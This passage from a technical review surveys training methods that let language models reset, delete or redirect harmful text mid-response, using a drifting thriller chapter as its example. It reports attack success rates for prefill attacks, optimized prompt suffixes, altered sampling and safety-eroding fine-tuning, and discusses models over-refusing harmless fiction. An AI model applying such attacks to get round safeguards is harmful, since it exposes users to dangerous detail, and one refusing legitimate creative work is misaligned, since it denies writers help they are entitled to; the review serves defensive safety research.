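| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 71.6% | 74.0% | 72.9% |
| FORTRESS, disguised requests | 74.3% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 80.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% |

Reset training was safer than SFT in all four safety tests, but standard RL did better on direct requests. The reset model was trained with both SFT and DPO, so a fairer comparison would have included a model trained with both but without the reset token. The XSTest result is discouraging for people who have harmless reasons to use alarming words, such as crime writers. The original model had answered 90.4% of the test's harmless requests, which contain such words.

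Peng and colleagues got better results with their own method, which teaches a model to correct its hidden reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (2026) has a similar aim despite its name, so neither method is a direct successor to resetting the visible answer.

In the other comparison, from *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic, and had them continue from partway through the toxic passage. For Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate was 52% with ordinary training, 45% with resetting and 9% with the researchers' own method, which replaces only the harmful passage. This test is closer to drift than the original tests because the answers start well, though the experimenters still supplied the harmful text.

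The result for resetting is hard to interpret. With only 100 test cases, the difference between 52% and 45% could be chance. Sel and colleagues also attribute the reset method they tested to Qi and colleagues, whose training teaches a model to turn from a harmful opening to a refusal. The result may therefore be weak evidence about the method that uses a reset token.

### A reset near the end of a chapter

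Suppose the model writing the pharmacist's chapter recognizes the problem at token 3,100 and resets. The writer loses the good scenes along with the aunt's answer, just as she would if software erased the whole response after an alarm. She also has to wait another 80 seconds for a second draft of the same length. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, using the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then a single offensive comment.

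The model could in principle copy the good scenes from its first draft, which is still in its context, but it had no practice at this in training. In the published examples, the text after a reset is a refusal or a request for clarification, so a model trained this way might respond to its own drift by refusing to write the thriller at all.

Zhang and colleagues found that one reset was nearly always enough because the next answer was almost always safe. That is easier to achieve with a refusal than with a second attempt at the same plot. Suppose that this plot leads to operational detail in 30% of drafts, and that the model catches 90% of those cases the first time but never resets twice. The share of finished chapters with operational detail is then

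0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 11.1%

If the model could reset as often as necessary and always caught 90% of cases, the share would be about 4%.

Needless resets are also a greater danger in a long story. If the model samples tokens at random and gives the reset token a probability of 0.01% at each step, it has a 25% chance of discarding the chapter during the 2,929 harmless tokens. A needless reset may also use up the model's only reset before anything has gone wrong. A logit bias of −5 on the reset token would reduce the chance of a needless reset to 0.2%.

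The same bias could make the model miss real drift. Suppose that once the aunt starts to answer, the model is unsure and gives the reset token a probability of 5% at each step. Without the bias, it has a 92% chance of resetting within 50 tokens, but with the bias only about 2%. The bias did little damage in the published tests, probably because the model was confident about openly harmful requests. It may be much less confident when the harm is a few lines of dialogue in an otherwise acceptable story.

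Developers could adapt the method by training on chapters that drifted, paired with versions in which the aunt doesn't reveal the dose. The model might then learn to restart with a story instead of a refusal. It would still have to regenerate everything before the nephew's question, including the rain and the brother's chair.

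## Training a model to delete only the harmful passage

A reset at token 3,100 of the pharmacist's chapter deletes 2,929 acceptable tokens along with the 171 harmful ones in the aunt's answer. To delete only that answer, a model would have to identify where the answer began. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to do this since 2023. Their best results come from tests in which they inserted harmful text into good answers, and such text is probably easier to remove than harmful text that develops gradually.

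### A backspace token

Small error rates add up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, a 4,000-token response has only about a 2% chance of containing none. Ordinary training also gives a model little practice in recovering from mistakes. In *SequenceMatch* (2023), Cundy and Ermon gave a model a backspace token that deletes the previous token.

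Researchers taught the model to use a backspace by occasionally inserting a random token into ordinary text and following it with a backspace. During training, they also had the model generate text and penalized it for straying from the kind of text in the dataset. When the finished model writes a backspace, the software restores the state the model was in before the deleted token, so the mistake no longer affects what the model writes next.

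The experiments used Llama-2-7B and did not involve safety. For web text, Cundy and Ermon measured how closely the model's writing resembled real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary training scored 0.85, ordinary training with the backspace scored 0.84, and the full method scored 0.91. Adding the backspace alone did not help, and the score improved only when the model also trained on its own writing with a different loss. In four published arithmetic problems with wrong digits inserted into the solution, the model deleted them every time. Cundy and Ermon count three of the final answers as correct, but only two match the solutions printed beside them.

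A backspace command works better for removing a wrong digit than a page of dialogue. Deleting the aunt's answer would take 171 backspaces in a row, and if the model had a 99% chance of continuing at each step, it would finish only 18% of the time. Cundy and Ermon's paper also provides the basis for a better command, one that deletes the last n tokens at once. They show that a model can delete any number of tokens from the end of its text without recalculating anything, whereas changing a word in the middle means reprocessing everything after it. Deleting n tokens would therefore take no more computation than a single backspace.

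### Copying a passage in order to replace it

In March 2025, Sel and colleagues applied deletion to harmful text with BSAFE, short for "backtracking for safety". After a harmful passage, the model writes a token that names the violation, such as toxicity or bias. It then copies the passage word for word, writes a second token and gives a replacement. The copy identifies what to remove, so the model doesn't have to count tokens. But the model has to repeat the harmful passage before fixing it, so in the pharmacist's chapter it would have to write out the aunt's answer twice.

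The training doesn't reward the model for writing a harmful passage the first time, but it does train the model to copy the passage, only after the token that marks it for removal.

Because each policy has its own token, a developer can use a logit bias to make some deletions more or less likely. In a writing tool, for instance, the developer could make deletions for violence less likely without changing those for dangerous instructions. Sel and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher, for whom a policy against medical information would be too strict.

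The researchers had Google's Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers as training data. The questions were not obviously harmful, and the answers began normally before one or more harmful sentences appeared, each with a safe replacement. These answers are closer to drift than answers to harmful requests are, but the harm could be very mild. In the example the researchers gave Gemma, someone asks how a good leader operates, and the sentence to correct is "He is smart and confident", because it assumes that the leader is a man. Correcting it only requires changing a pronoun, which is much easier than finding something else for the aunt to say.

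BSAFE lowered the attack success rate in prefill tests. On the 100 cases from the comparison with resetting, the rate was 52% to 69% for four ordinary assistant models and 6% to 9% for the BSAFE versions. On HEx-PHI, a public set of 300 harmful requests, again with harmful openings, it fell from 61–77% to 5–6.3%.

The method changed scores on two mathematics benchmarks by at most half a percentage point, but it seems to have made the model worse at ordinary chat. Sel and colleagues later compared answers to ordinary chat requests, with Gemini 2.0 as the judge. The model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of the comparisons, and the ordinary model won 71.8%. They attribute this to the synthetic training answers, which were generic and of lower quality.

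Developers often fine-tune a model further, which can wear away its safety training. The deletion tokens can also help limit this damage. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples, but kept it close to its original predictions wherever the original model gave the deletion tokens a combined probability above 1%. On HEx-PHI requests with harmful openings, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 80.3% when they protected only the first few tokens of each response. The probability of deletion seems to work as a rough harm score at every position, much like a streaming monitor's score.

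### A command to delete X tokens

Sel and colleagues, largely the same group, presented Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback (RLBF) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. In this method, the model writes two tokens instead of copying the harmful passage. One gives the category of harm, and the other means "delete the last X tokens", with a number in place of X. The software removes those tokens from the text shown to the user, and the model carries on writing. If the user should never see the deleted tokens, the software holds the text in a buffer first.

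Suppose that each method recognizes the problem at token 3,100 and marks the aunt's answer exactly. Before the model can begin a new answer, it has to write or delete the following number of tokens:

| Method | Tokens or deletions needed | Time at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Reset, then rewrite the chapter so far | 2,930 | 58.6 s |
| One backspace for each token | 171 | 3.4 s |
| BSAFE | 173 | 3.5 s |
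| RLBF | 2 | 0.04 s |

RLBF's advantage depends on the model choosing the right X. If it chooses 150, the first 21 tokens of the aunt's answer stay in the story, which may include the name of the substance. If it chooses 300, it also deletes 129 acceptable tokens.

Unlike SequenceMatch, RLBF doesn't restore the model's earlier state, so the deleted text stays in the model's context. The nephew might then repeat the dose a page later, or refer to an answer that the reader never saw. Restoring the earlier state would prevent this but leave the model with no record of its mistake, so each new attempt would be just as likely to give the dose. If 12 of every 16 continuations after the nephew's question give it, the model would need four attempts on average to write one that doesn't.

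### Planting violations in good answers

The model first learns the command through SFT on a new kind of data called BSAFE+. The researchers start with a good answer from the model they intend to train. They pick a random point in the answer and have a language model continue from there with a harmful passage that fits the context. They instruct it to make the harm subtle and not to use phrases that would give away the change.

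The researchers have the original answer, so they know where the harmful passage starts, how long it is and how a good answer would continue. That continuation is also in the model's own style. Sel and colleagues report that the model trained on BSAFE+ data won 49.4% of comparisons with the ordinary model, so the loss of quality almost disappeared.

Sometimes the deletion has to start slightly before the harmful claim. In one example, an answer about a vaccine continues with "There also are", and the harmful claim begins at the next word. Deleting only the claim would leave an unfinished sentence, so X also has to cover "There also are".

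The paper's formula for these examples seems to contain a mistake. Let p be the request, r₁ the good text before the insertion, v the inserted violation and r₂ the good text after it. The paper gives

input = p, r₁

target = category, delete X, r₂

The violation appears in neither line, although X depends on its length. Taken literally, many such examples would train the model to delete acceptable text at random points. If v were the aunt's answer, the input would end at token 2,929, and a command to delete 171 tokens would remove the acceptable text from token 2,759 to token 2,929.

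The input presumably includes v as well, which makes the loss

loss = −log P(category, delete X, r₂ | p, r₁, v)

As in reset training, the model then reads the harmful text without learning to write it. This version fits the paper's description of the finished model, which issues the command straight after the violating tokens. It would also explain how the training could succeed. However, another passage says the command and the safe continuation replace the violation in the data, which is closer to the literal formula. The code would show which version was used, but the researchers did not release it with the paper.

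Even with the right formula, a model may learn to recognize planted mistakes without learning to recognize its own. In *Reviser* (2026), Diab trained small models, with 100 million and 300 million parameters, to write and edit text by moving a cursor. For about one token in 20, the training data had the model type a wrong token from a nearby part of the text and delete it immediately. Diab then planted single tokens and measured how likely the models were to delete them:

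| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the previous token | 85–87% |
| Token from nearby text, as in training | 51–53% |
| Random token | 14–19% |
| Plausible substitute | 5% |
| Correct token | 4% |

The models deleted plausible substitutes about as rarely as correct tokens. This is sometimes acceptable, since a plausible substitute may be good writing. But the aunt's answer is plausible too, and a model that had learned to delete only what looks out of place would leave it alone. In a separate experiment, training on plausible wrong tokens didn't solve the problem, and the model learned little about deleting random or repeated tokens.

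Late corrections were also harder to teach. When the training examples delayed each deletion until the end of the text, the model's writing became noticeably less predictable to a second language model, a sign of lower quality. Diab tested only whether a model deleted a token immediately, not how well it made delayed corrections. Harmful passages may also be easier to recognize than small errors of wording, especially for a larger model.

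### What the rewards encourage

After SFT, RLBF trains the model on its own responses, so it no longer depends on planted text. RLBF compares several responses to each request, and a separate language model, the critic, checks them for violations to determine their rewards. Training still includes the SFT examples so that the model doesn't forget how to use the command.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
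| Safe response with no deletion | +1 |
| Violation deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Violation deleted, but the continuation is unsafe, incoherent or unhelpful | −0.2 |
| Acceptable text deleted | −0.5 |
| Violation left in place | −1 |

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it deletes anything. Let q be the probability that the latest passage contains a violation, and s the probability that the model can repair it well. Assume that the rest of the response is safe. The expected rewards are

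keep: (1 − q) · 1 + q · (−1) = 1 − 2q

delete: q · [s − 0.2(1 − s)] − 0.5(1 − q) = q(0.3 + 1.2s) − 0.5

Deleting is better when the second is larger than the first, which gives

q > 1.5 / (2.3 + 1.2s)

A model that always repairs well (s = 1) should delete when q is above 0.43, while one that never does (s = 0) should delete only when q is above 0.65.

Both thresholds are high for a dangerous recipe. A developer who considers a released recipe nine times as bad as an interrupted story needs a threshold of 0.1. With perfect repairs and the other rewards unchanged, reaching that threshold would require changing the penalty for leaving a violation in place from −1 to −12.5.

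The rewards also seem lenient towards two kinds of bad repair. If the model deletes the dose and then writes it again, it loses only 0.2, even though the user still gets the dose. And if it deletes 300 tokens when 171 would have been enough, it still gets the full +1, as long as the remaining text is coherent and useful. The model may therefore learn to delete too much, which is safer than deleting too little but could remove several good paragraphs from a novelist's draft.

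Strictly speaking, q is the probability that the critic would find a violation, because the reward depends on the critic's verdict. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5 detected only 48% of harmful responses. With a critic like that, q would be only 0.48 even if the model assigned a probability of 1 to having written something harmful. Deleting would then increase the expected reward only if more than about 69% of the model's repairs succeeded.

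RLBF's critic did much better in the researchers' own check, with accuracy between 97.6% and 98.0% across three versions of its instructions. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts and responses for the check, with violations of high, medium or low severity. But all 100 pairs seem to contain a violation. If they do, the check measures how often the critic finds harm but not how often it flags acceptable text.

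False alarms seem likely in fiction because the critic's instructions are strict about wording. One example in the instructions marks the word "man" as a violation in a sentence that describes a good leader as a man who works hard. A critic that applied the same standard to a thriller could flag much of an unpleasant detective's dialogue, which would teach the model to delete lines that have nothing to do with poison.

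### Inserted violations and harmful requests

The main tests used five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Sel and colleagues took requests from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In one test they inserted violations partway through the responses, and in the other they gave the models harmful requests and let them answer. The ranges cover all five models:

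| Training | Attack success, inserted violations | Attack success, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Ordinary RL | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Circuit breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| SFT on BSAFE+ data | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it is about to produce something harmful.

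On inserted violations, SFT alone did as well as the full method, which makes sense because SFT trained the model on the same kind of text. RL made a large difference only when the models wrote the harmful text themselves. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar gap between prefill tests and the model's own answers after teaching resets with SFT alone. The second column is more informative about unprompted drift, although the user in those tests did ask for something harmful.

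The first column may also be weak evidence of whether the model deleted the right passage. Ordinary models can't remove inserted text, so a judge scoring whole responses would presumably have counted nearly all of theirs as harmful. Their rates of 68% to 81% suggest that the judge mainly scored what the models wrote after the inserted text. If so, a model could choose the wrong X, leave part of the violation in place and still pass.

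RLBF also resisted two other kinds of attack, one that adds an optimized string to the prompt and one that changes how the software samples tokens. Across four combinations of attack and test set, attacks succeeded 1.0% to 4.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% to 84.3% for ordinary models. On inserted violations, three of the smaller models stopped 96% to 98% of hate speech but 92% to 94% of text about illegal drugs. A thriller about poisoning is closer to the drug category, though the difference between the two is small.

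The trained models scored within 0.3 percentage points of the original models on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model deletes acceptable fiction. The researchers trained each model only once and reported no error bars, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Avoiding harm and repairing it

Sel and colleagues suggest that RL helped partly by teaching the model to avoid writing harmful text in the first place. Their own ablation suggests that most of the benefit came from repair. They took a finished RLBF model and prevented it from writing the deletion tokens, then gave it the harmful requests again:

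| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24% |
| RLBF, all deletion blocked | 18% |
| RLBF, deletion blocked only mid-answer | 7% |
| RLBF | 1% |

Without deletion, the RLBF model was only 6 percentage points safer than the ordinary model. Deletion accounted for the other 17 points of the 23-point improvement. The RLBF model apparently still wrote something harmful in response to nearly one in five requests, then removed it almost every time.

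Blocking deletion may exaggerate this slightly, because a model that would have stopped after three harmful words has to keep writing and may produce a full harmful answer. Still, the result fits the rewards. If a model repairs 94% of its violations well and the other repairs fail, writing something harmful and deleting it earns 0.93 on average, barely less than the 1 for a safe response. A developer who wanted the model to avoid harmful text more often could lower the reward for a good repair to 0.8. If every repair were good, that would raise the threshold for deleting from 0.43 to only 0.45.

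Avoiding harmful text would be better for most users than deleting it afterward. It works in any program and needs no buffer to hide text, while deletion works only if the software carries out the model's delete command. If a program running an RLBF model ignored that command, readers would see both the harmful passage and the attempt to delete it.

The mid-answer result is the most relevant one for long stories, because a story that drifts would depend almost entirely on deletions made partway through. Deletions in the middle of an answer reduced attack success from 7% to 1%, about a third of the total benefit from deletion. The rest presumably came from deletions near the start, where answers to harmful requests tend to go wrong.

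### Deleting part of a gradual slide

The pharmacist's chapter is a fairly easy case for deletion because her answer is a single passage with a recognizable beginning. But deleting it leaves the text that led to it, in which the nephew is still asking for the dose. This is an important difference from the BSAFE+ training examples, where the text before the violation came from a good answer and the model only has to return to the safe continuation it would have written anyway.

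It may therefore help to delete more than the harmful passage. If 12 of 16 continuations after the nephew's question are harmful, a model that deletes only the answer has a 75% chance of giving the dose again. Suppose it also deletes the question, perhaps another 30 tokens, and only two of 16 continuations from there are harmful. The chance of a safe continuation then rises from 25% to 87.5%. RLBF's rewards don't penalize a longer deletion that produces a good story, and this apparent weakness could be useful here because it allows the model to delete the question too.

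The model would still need practice on stories that drift, and RL provides little of it if drift is rare. If one chapter in 1,000 drifts and the model writes 16 chapters for each request, only about 1.6% of these groups of 16 will contain a drifted chapter. In nearly all the others, every chapter will earn the same reward, so the model will learn nothing from comparing them. Developers could instead collect drifted chapters and turn them into SFT examples, setting the deletion point at the last place where most continuations are safe. They would also need a good continuation for each example, because a drifted chapter has no original version to return to.

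Noticing harm late also forces the model to delete harmless text, because the command always counts back from the latest token. Suppose the model notices the harmful passage only at token 3,500, well after the aunt has finished. To remove the 250 harmful tokens of her full answer, it must also delete the 321 tokens of the harmless scene that follows, for a total of 571.

A slide can also spread harmful details across a response. For example, the chapter might name the substance at token 700 while describing the shop, mention a dose at token 1,900 in a conversation about a patient, and explain the preparation at token 2,600. Each detail is of little help alone, but a reader could combine them. Deleting only the last leaves the other two, and deleting all three with one command removes the roughly 1,900 tokens from the first to the last, most of them harmless.

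A model that could move around its own text might handle this better. Diab also trained an editing version of Reviser, which starts from a finished draft, moves to each place that needs changing and replaces only those words. It needed a third as many steps as a model that rewrote the whole text. But it also made unnecessary changes. When given sentences that people had already corrected, it altered 67% to 69% of them in one test set and at least 95% in another, more than the rewriting model did in either. An editor like this might change harmless text while removing a harmful passage.

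In some stories, the plot depends on the harmful detail. If each scene of a heist works out the next step in defeating a real lock, and the characters succeed because every step is right, no single deletion will make the story safe and keep it coherent. The model would have to change how the heist works.

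## Training a model to change course without deleting anything

A model that sees the problem coming in the heist story can write the next step of the break-in differently. This needs no delete command, so it works in any program, but everything the model has already written stays in the response. The first methods taught models to stop and refuse, and later ones try to keep the response useful after the model changes course.

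### Refusing after a harmful start

The oldest approach comes from the 2024 paper in which Qi and colleagues identified shallow safety alignment. They pointed out that a model can make a whole harmful answer improbable by suppressing only its first token. If that token has a probability of zero, so does the full answer, even if the model would be certain to complete the rest once someone supplied the token. To fix this, they trained the model to refuse from later positions too.

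Each recovery example combines a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The researchers kept the first k tokens of the harmful answer and attached the refusal directly to them. In one example, a list of bomb-making steps stops after the first ingredient, and the next words are "I cannot fulfill your request."

They set k to 0 in half of the examples, which makes those ordinary refusals. In the other half, they drew k at random from 1 to 100. Only a quarter of the examples therefore have more than 50 harmful tokens before the refusal. The loss was

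loss = −0.2 · mean of log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − 0.8 · mean of log P(y′ | x′)

Here x′ is a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca collection, and y′ is the model's response to it before this training. The second term discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. As in reset training, the model reads the harmful tokens without learning to write them.

With only 256 safety examples, this made a large difference to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had ordinary safety training:

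| Attack on harmful requests | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a general comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of the model's responses that a judge preferred fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

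These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later tests found that the protection weakens after longer harmful openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a Gemma model with this kind of training refused only about half the time after 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest opening in the original recipe. Further fine-tuning can also weaken safety deep in a response, and the lost safety is hard to restore. Bach and colleagues developed a repair method that beat the alternatives they tried, but 44.5% of prefill attacks still succeeded afterwards.

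Young gives a theoretical reason why recovery training works and why its depth is limited. He adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the model, partway through a harmful prefix, fails to write a "recovery token" such as the start of "I cannot". Suppose the model originally gives such tokens a combined probability p₀ at position t. Once the harm is settled and ordinary safety training has no more effect, the ideal new probability is

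p = σ(log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + μ · γ^(t−1))

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, μ is the strength of the penalty and γ controls how quickly it fades. If p₀ is 0.1%, μ is 5 and γ is 0.999, p is about 13% near the start and 8.5% at token 100. At token 3,000 it is 0.13%, almost back where it began. Setting γ to 1 would keep the effect constant, but it would also push the model further from its original behaviour over a long response.

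The pharmacist's chapter shows two other weaknesses. The first is that every recovery example begins with a harmful request, so a model may learn to refuse only when it sees a bad request and a bad answer together. The second term of the loss could make this worse, since it rewards the model for answering harmless instructions as it did before, and a request for a thriller is harmless. The second weakness is that the definition of a recovery token fits fiction badly. Young's examples include "I", which begins many refusals but could just as easily begin the aunt's answer.

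### Preferring an earlier correction

A second approach used preferences instead of imitation. In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) first measured how often existing models corrected harmful answers on their own. They took 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, gave each model 10 to 80 tokens of the answer, and sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the model corrected itself in each continuation.

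The ten models differed widely, with Llama3-Instruct 8B correcting itself in 96% of continuations on average and Vicuna 7B in 15%. Larger models were not always better, as Qwen2 7B corrected itself in 85% of continuations and the 72-billion-parameter version in only 18%. Some models did worse as the harmful opening grew, but Llama2-Chat and Vicuna got worse and then improved. Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer opening may make the harm easier to recognize, or that some models add a warning after they have finished saying something harmful. Such a warning counts as a correction here, although it comes too late to protect anyone.

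To train models to correct themselves sooner, the researchers took 50,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They cut each answer at punctuation marks roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. At each cut, they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and had Llama2-Chat 7B write the rest. With a fully safe answer and the uncorrected harmful one, this gave six responses to each request. They ranked the safe answer first, then the four corrections from earliest to latest, and the uncorrected answer last. The six responses form 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 pairs in total. Three people checked 200 of the synthetic responses and judged 98% to be successful corrections.

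The ranking trains the model to turn back early much more often than late. Two corrected responses to the same request share their text up to the earlier cut, and the shared tokens cancel out of the DPO loss, as they did in reset training. Each pair therefore compares turning back with carrying on at one point. That comparison comes at the first token in five of the 15 pairs, at the first cut in four, at the second in three, at the third in two and at the last in one. Only three pairs teach the model to turn back in the second half of an answer, where a drifting story is most likely to need correcting.

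After DPO training, Llama2-Chat 7B corrected itself in 83% of continuations, up from 62%, while Qwen2 7B rose only from 85% to 87%. Adversarial attacks that add optimized text to the prompt succeeded against Llama 39% of the time, down from 71%, but the success rates of two other kinds of attack fell by only one or two percentage points on either model. Xu and colleagues put the decline in general ability at less than 1%. That seems too low, since Qwen's score on the chat test MT-Bench fell from 8.41 to 7.95.

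The published examples are no smoother than those from recovery training. One response reads "When writing a death threat, Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A user who asked for help with a threat has little reason to object to such an abrupt change, but it would be a problem for a novelist if a chapter ended this way.

The preference for early correction can also make a model correct too early in a story. Refusing at the first token is the earliest possible correction, and it is the right response to a harmful request. For the thriller, though, it would mean refusing to write the chapter. The model should instead change course somewhere between the nephew's question and the first usable detail.

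### A correction that switches on when needed

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) trains models to change course at about that point. The method is for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, but nothing in its design depends on the images.

Each training example has four parts: the user's request, the response up to just before its first risky token, a short transition such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The researchers discard the risky text that originally followed. In recovery examples, the refusal comes after harmful text, whereas a perfect SafeRI correction would come before any harmful text appeared.

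To build the examples, several AI agents picked out unsafe responses from a public safety dataset and located the boundary in each. A stronger model then wrote the transition and the continuation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that placing the boundary takes judgment, because unsafe content can emerge gradually. The model interrupts harmless text if the boundary is too early, and lets some of the harm through if it is too late.

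The system has two trained parts, and the original model's weights stay fixed. The first is a recogniser, a probe with about 8,000 parameters that reads the model's last layer at every token and estimates the probability r_t that the response is about to become unsafe. The second is a set of about six million extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which the software can switch on or off. Training adjusts these weights so that the model writes the transition and the safe continuation.

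During generation, the adapter stays off until r_t exceeds 0.8. The software then switches it on for the next eight tokens, and restarts the count whenever r_t exceeds 0.8 again. The recogniser's score arrives too late to affect the token the model is currently choosing, so the adapter always switches on one token late. If the first risky word is the name of the substance and r_t passes 0.8 only just before it, the unmodified model still writes at least the first token of the name.

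Ma and colleagues compared this with leaving the same adapter on permanently and with ordinary DPO. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, where higher is better. XSTest, one of the five safety tests, includes both harmless requests with alarming words and harmful ones, so a model loses points for refusing too much as well as too little:

| Method | Safety, average of five tests | General ability, average of three tests | XSTest |
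|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 | 90.50 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | 90.50 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | 81.33 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 | 86.89 |

The gain in safety looks modest because the original model was already fairly safe. On one set of harmful requests about images, the share of unsafe responses fell from 4.5% to 0.75%. Applying the correction only when necessary clearly preserved general ability better than the alternatives. On three other models, safety rose by about one point or less, and changes in general ability ranged from −1.5 to +1.2 points.

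Some of this may reflect careful tuning, since the researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 using five tests that also appear in their main results. Lengthening the correction window from eight tokens to 12 lowered the safety average to 86.54, no better than the original model, even though leaving the adapter on all the time gave the highest score. Training with different random seeds moved the average by only about 0.1 points, so chance in training doesn't easily explain the drop. Perhaps the method is sensitive to exactly where the adapter switches off.

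Ma and colleagues also checked whether the recogniser responds to the answer or just to the request. They gave it pairs of unfinished answers to the same XSTest prompts, one safe and one unsafe. It caught 92% of the unsafe ones, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. These results are encouraging, but the safe answers refused or redirected the request and the unsafe ones showed willingness to comply, so a recogniser could do well just by telling refusal from compliance. That would not separate the harmful pages of the pharmacist's chapter from the harmless ones, because they all comply with the novelist's request.

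The researchers sorted the adapter's first activations by cause. One category was harm that the model introduces by itself when the request isn't clearly unsafe. This is close to drift as defined here, and few other studies count it. Most activations came from risky requests, as expected in safety tests, and between 3.9% and 8.0% were false alarms in harmless text. False alarms would make up a far larger share of activations on ordinary story requests, where real harm is rare.

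### Scoring the finished response

SafeRI still teaches the model to change course at a specific point. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, instead rewards a finished response for being both useful and safe, and leaves the model to work out how to produce one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this training as part of a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

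Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two stages. In SFT, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a safe answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In RL, graders then give each response two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a milder one. The helpfulness score h covers direct help with the user's task and indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. Because the two scores are multiplied, a seriously harmful response scores low even if it is very helpful, and so does a useless response that is safe.

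With some invented scores, the reward for different responses to the thriller request might be:

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter in which the aunt gives the dose | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chapter in which she won't say | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Chapter that breaks off in a refusal just before the dose | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Refusal to write the chapter | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

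This suits drift much better than training that sorts requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. That training would treat the thriller as a request to answer, so the first chapter in the table would count as a success. Here the chapter scores no higher than a refusal, even though the user did nothing wrong and the request contained no warning signs.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier model trained on refusals, and two smaller models that differed only in their safety training with each other. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses 9 percentage points more often than o3 on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points more often on malicious ones. The benefit was smaller in the controlled pair, where safety improved on unclear requests and stayed about the same on malicious ones, while responses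 became more helpful.

The remaining failures also became less severe. Among the responses to 620 prompts related to dangerous biology that a grader judged unsafe, 42.7% of o3's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses overall, so the total number of serious failures must have fallen by more than these percentages suggest. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, but severity shifted in the same direction in the controlled pair. When people rated answers about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy, they called a third fewer of the controlled model's responses clearly unsafe.

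For a drifting story, a less severe failure might mean that the aunt names a class of medicine instead of a dose. That would be an improvement, but these tests can't show whether it happens, because all the prompts concerned sensitive subjects. OpenAI's method also assigns each prompt a safety category before the graders apply the matching policy, so a request for a tense chapter might never enter this part of training. A developer who wanted the reward to prevent drift would have to apply it to ordinary creative requests as well, with graders that can find a few harmful lines in a long text.

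### Finding the place where the story went wrong

Even a perfect grader gives the model only one number for the whole chapter. Suppose the model writes four chapters and receives rewards of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. A simple form of RL subtracts the average reward, about 0.74, from each chapter's reward. Every token in the last chapter therefore gets the same weight, −0.64, and training makes all of them less likely. This includes the 250 tokens of the aunt's answer and the other 3,750, such as the description of rain on the shop window.

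Over many chapters, the errors should mostly cancel out, because rain also appears in chapters with high rewards, but the dose doesn't. The model can therefore learn where stories go wrong without anyone telling it, but only if it writes enough stories that go wrong.

A score for the whole chapter is also better at teaching the model to avoid the harmful passage than to recover from it. Once the aunt has given a full recipe and s has fallen to 0, nothing she says afterwards can raise the reward, which is the harm horizon again. OpenAI's graded score reduces this problem a little. If naming the substance lowers s to 0.6 and adding the dose lowers it to 0.1, a model that has already named the substance still gets a higher reward for stopping there than for adding the dose, whereas a simple safe-or-unsafe score would give both the same reward.

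One remedy would be to start training in the middle of the story. Researchers could save chapters up to the nephew's question, have the model write several continuations of each, and reward each continuation separately. Differences in reward would then come only from what happened after the question. The training signal could also be stronger, because Young's upper limit on the gradient at each token grows with the square root of that token's share of the variance in harm. If one chapter in 1,000 contains operational detail, the total variance is about 0.001. If 12 of every 16 continuations contain it, the total variance is about 0.19. If the variance were spread over the tokens in the same way in both cases, the limit would be about 14 times as high for the continuations.

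### Three corrections to the same scene

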